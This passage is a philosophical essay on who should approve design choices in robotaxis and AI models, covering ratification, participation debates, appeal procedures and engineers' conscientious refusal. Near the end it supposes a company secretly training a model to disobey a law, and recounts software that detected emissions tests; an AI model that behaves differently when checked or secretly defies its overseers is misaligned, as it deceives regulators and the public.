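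His account explains why somebody has to decide, but not who. It also fits the cyclist's gap less neatly than it fits gene editing. The company can change the gap overnight with a software update, which makes the decision look more like the choice of school. But an update can't undo a death that the old setting caused. The cars also have to leave some distance every time they overtake, so the company's number applies until a public body decides.

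Experience wouldn't quickly expose a bad setting either. In the invented figures for overtaking, an average of eight cyclists die in every 10 billion overtakings at five feet, and four at seven feet. A fleet that overtook a billion cyclists a year would need a decade to reach 10 billion. Even then, a fleet using five feet would have about a 10% chance of killing four cyclists or fewer, four being the average for seven feet. Being able to reverse a choice is a good reason to skip prior approval only if evidence of harm would arrive soon.

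A design choice therefore needs ratification if it puts a basic good at stake for people who can't easily avoid it, reasonable people who agree on the facts would still disagree about it, and no public rule settles the matter. If the harm would be irreversible or slow to appear, ratification should come before release.

| | Wheel bolt | Gap for cyclists | AI model's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a basic good at stake? | Yes, life | Yes, life | Sometimes, such as a tenant's home |
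| Can people easily avoid it? | No | No | Users often can, but third parties often can't |
| Would reasonable people disagree? | Not if every option is strong enough | Yes, between five and seven feet | About some values |
| How can the maker reverse it? | Recall the cars | Update the software | Retrain the model |
| Does it need ratification? | Only through a general standard | Yes | In part |

Public bodies can ratify a number like the gap a car must leave when passing a cyclist. Since 2020, Germany's traffic regulations have required at least 1.5 metres (about five feet) in towns and 2 metres (about 6.5 feet) elsewhere. A company could still choose seven feet in town, which in the invented example would protect cyclists but make its passengers worse off. That may be acceptable, because passengers who know about the policy can take another service, while cyclists can't choose which cars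 pass them.

### Which of a model's values?

For AI models, the difficulty is separating the values that need approval from those a company or user may choose freely. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would exempt some values from public choice. They want developers to train every model to be competent, within firm limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, models could adapt to different cultures and to reasonable disagreements, for example over economic growth and conservation.

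Their main reason is that a legitimate procedure can still produce bad norms. About 30% of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In a survey they cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe at work was never justifiable, so a model that followed local opinion might help an official arrange a bribe.

Kazeev and Phan rightly separate the legitimacy of a procedure from the quality of its norms, but the distinction also limits their own proposal. An AI company would not be entitled to impose their floor of norms even if every norm in it were excellent. They partly address this by asking developers to publish each version of the floor with its reasons and let regulators, researchers and affected communities challenge it. Reasonable people would also have little objection to some of the norms, such as a ban on fabricating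 evidence. But the floor leaves much of the disagreement unresolved, since an honest, accurate and lawful letter to a tenant can still be either gentle or frightening.

### The dispute over "democratising AI"

Even if a choice needs approval, it doesn't follow that more people should take part in making it. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. He makes five objections:

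- AI does not create the kind of demand for legitimacy that wider participation would answer.
- New forms of participation overlap with the institutions that already govern AI.
- Participation uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- Popular decisions have moral blind spots and so create problems of their own.
- Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the call.

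The panels, with their 12,000 days a year, illustrate the objection about resources. A retired engineer or a company's lobbyist could attend far more easily than a nurse who works nights. The nurse might have less influence over a city that ran hundreds of panels than over one that only held elections. The objection about overlap also has force for robotaxis, which already need permits from public agencies in places such as California.

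Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, take the opposite view. They think people should help set an AI system's aims, its use of data and the risks it may impose, not merely complain about its mistakes. They compare AI to infrastructure such as utilities, which affects almost everyone, is essential to daily life and needs collective management. They give four arguments. People should have a say in decisions that affect them. Minorities need a role in design because models trained on large datasets can miss their values. Communities should be able to form their own views of what is true and valuable, which is harder if a few companies control what they read. And the public produced much of the data that companies use.

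One ranking of ways to govern AI has four tiers, based on how much power people have. At the bottom, consumers can do little more than fill in surveys. Arrangements led by companies come next, followed by those led by governments. At the top, citizens control AI through bodies such as local data trusts and assemblies.

The nine projects they examine give their case mixed support. People connected with the Pittsburgh food charity helped to design an algorithm that, when tested on past donations, sent more food to organisations serving poorer areas. But many of the projects shared knowledge more than power. In an African-language translation project, outside organisations turned some of the volunteers' work into saleable assets.

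An article in Tech Policy Press argues that even a tiny fraction of AI development budgets would be enough to pay for rapid public input. That seems right, and paying participants would help the nurse too, though it would not give her more time. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but they accept that people still disagree about what democratising AI means.

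Himmelreich does not want companies to rule by default, but he would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic rather than add more participation. Mushkani and colleagues accept that in fields such as medicine and aviation, communities might set the overall values while specialists guide the technical parameters. *Power to the People?* (2022) supports participation in AI but concedes that democratic institutions and laws are better suited to settling some norms. Each of these positions is consistent with letting an accountable public body set the cyclist's gap.

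Himmelreich disagrees more sharply with Maas and Aarón Moreno Inglés over whether AI needs any new source of legitimacy. According to their chapter in Maas's *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), Himmelreich thinks three things could justify the burdens of participation: coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, and involvement in a system of cooperation. He denies that AI adds any of these. When an AI system coerces people, as in a court, he says the institution using it was already coercive. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts rely on it. They also argue that nobody can separate a technology's effects from those of the society around it.

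Their reply stretches the idea of coercion a long way. People can't opt out of the electricity grid either, but that doesn't mean they must approve every transformer. Himmelreich's view fits the case of robotaxis better. The state licenses the robotaxi, and if a cyclist blocks its path in protest, the police may move her. The coercive power here is the state's existing power over traffic, which is a good reason to make the traffic authorities more accountable but a weaker reason to build a new institution for every AI product.

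### Power that people can challenge

No council will anticipate every setting. Two other approaches rely less on prior approval and more on what people can do about a decision once they know about it.

In the republican tradition of political philosophy, non-domination is an ideal of freedom. Maas defines domination as living under someone else's uncontrolled power. The subjects of a kind dictator are still dominated, because nothing prevents the dictator from mistreating them. A robotaxi company likewise dominates cyclists if it can shrink the gap it leaves them whenever it likes. It stops dominating them when they can challenge the gap and someone independent can make the company change it.

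Voluntary consultation does not achieve this, because the company decides whom to invite and what to ignore. The European Union's AI Act has been criticised for leaving consultation voluntary. One of its recitals says only that organisations deploying high-risk AI "could involve relevant stakeholders" when they assess its impact. Maas and Moreno Inglés, who make this criticism, propose that the law require an independent person or body to take part in the design process, advise on whom to include and check what developers do with the advice. Developers would have to publish the input they received and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. Their chapter also explores cooperative ownership of AI, since owners hold much of the power. But the vehicles of a cooperative owned by its workers and passengers could still pass too close to cyclists, who are not among its owners.

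A right to challenge covers thousands of settings that no panel would have time to approve. But a successful challenge comes too late to help the person whose death revealed the problem. The right also favours people with the organisation and money to bring a case. And an independent body settling a dispute over whether a setting should be five feet or seven still needs some basis for choosing, so non-domination works best alongside a public rule.

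Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed the other approach, accountability for reasonableness, in the 1990s for American health insurers. An insurer with a limited budget must refuse to pay for some treatments, although fair-minded people disagree about which. Daniels and Sabin thought its refusals could be legitimate if they met four conditions:

1. **Publicity.** The insurer publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
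2. **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting members' needs with limited resources.
3. **Appeal.** Members can challenge a decision, and the insurer can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. **Enforcement.** Somebody makes sure that the insurer meets the other three conditions.

A robotaxi company could follow the same procedure. In deciding how much room its cars should leave cyclists, it could cite "five feet causes the fewest deaths" as a relevant reason, but not "three feet will please our investors." A cyclists' association could appeal with evidence that riders swerve more on steep hills, and the company would have to answer it. This would be much better than giving no explanation, and it would suit the many settings that matter somewhat but do not justify a vote.

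The comparison with insurance is imperfect, however. An insurer that refuses one member an expensive drug can spend the money on treating other members, and each member may one day benefit from the pool, but the cyclist has joined no pool. The company would also have relevant reasons for either a five-foot or a seven-foot gap. If its own staff heard the appeals, they would be judging a dispute between their employer and a stranger. For a choice this serious, the enforcement condition therefore needs a public body that can impose a different answer.

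### From a rule to a number in the software

Suppose a city council requires robotaxis to leave cyclists five feet. Its engineers still have plenty to do. They must decide whether to measure from the car's mirror or its door, and from the cyclist's elbow or her wheel. The actual gap will also vary, because sensors are imperfect and cyclists wobble. If it varies around the car's target according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 feet, the target must be

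5 + 0.4*z*,

where *z* depends on how often the car may fall short. To leave at least five feet in 95% of overtakings, *z* is 1.64 and the car should aim for about 5.7 feet. To do so in 99.9% of them, *z* is 3.09 and the target is about 6.2 feet. On a road with room for 5.7 feet but not 6.2, the stricter car must wait behind the cyclist.

The council may never have realised that it had to choose a percentage. If engineers noticed the gap and picked a figure themselves, they would be deciding how much protection the rule gives. They should tell the council how each figure would affect cyclists and journey times, and let it choose a figure or a range. Engineers can decide where to measure from themselves, because the rule is meant to protect the cyclist's body rather than her wheel.

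The work on a model's values can be divided similarly. Steingrüber and Baum split it into identifying the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. For example, the public could list the reasons for and against a firm letter to a tenant, and experts could add any it missed. Steingrüber and Baum leave open which steps suit which group, but the left-turn case suggests that experts have no special claim to judge how strong the reasons are.

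Engineers also have to report when later changes alter a choice that the public has approved. A regulator can't read every update, so it might ask to see only those expected to raise any group's risk of serious injury by 1% or more. That threshold should apply to the total change since the last approval. Otherwise, fifty updates that each raised cyclists' risk by 0.9% would together raise it by 57% (1.009⁵⁰ ≈ 1.57) without any of them reaching the regulator. Only the engineers can keep that running total, and an independent auditor could check it.

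### When may an engineer refuse?

An engineer may think that what the public has approved is gravely wrong. If she believes five feet is indefensible, she can decline to program it, explain why, resign, and campaign for seven. None of this decides the matter for anyone else, because the company can give the work to a colleague and the council can still have its rule. A society that respects its members' moral judgement should protect this kind of conscientious refusal even when it thinks they are mistaken.

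Refusal becomes a veto when an engineer uses her control over the system to stop the public from getting what it legitimately chose. The clearest case is when she does this secretly. If she set the gap to seven feet without telling anyone, she would shift some of the danger from cyclists to passengers. The council would believe its rule was in force, so nobody would know to object.

The line is harder to draw when an engineer is difficult to replace. If only one person understands the overtaking software, her resignation could delay the council's rule for months. She is still free to leave, since nobody should have to do work they find abhorrent, but she should give notice and document what she knows. If she withheld the documentation until the council changed its mind, she would no longer just be refusing the work, but using her position to gain bargaining power that no other citizen has.

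Engineers can also refuse together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies. If every capable company had agreed to refuse until the government abandoned the programme, a small group of people with rare skills would have overruled an elected government. They might have been right about the drones, but their own consciences would not have been enough to justify overruling it.

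Companies face a similar choice when a government regulates what their AI models may tell people. Kazeev and Phan think a company can comply with a law that requires a model to leave something out, if it reads the law narrowly and discloses the omission. If the law requires the model to state a falsehood, they see no honest way to comply, so the company must obey or leave the market. Leaving would be an open refusal, while promising to obey and secretly training the model to do otherwise would be a veto. Some people would think that veto justified against a government that forces models to lie.

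Sometimes an engineer's refusal protects a public decision. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled the cars' pollution only during those tests. An engineer who refused to write it would have upheld limits that public authorities had set. In 2017 a US court sentenced one of the engineers involved, James Liang, to 40 months in prison.

There are also decisions that no public body is entitled to make. If a council ordered robotaxis to leave less room for cyclists of one race, an engineer who blocked the update would not be overriding a legitimate decision. She would be if she blocked a five-foot passing distance, because reasonable people can defend that distance to the cyclists and passengers whose lives depend on it. An engineer may misjudge which kind of decision she is facing, so she should normally block an update openly, so that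 a court or regulator can overrule her.
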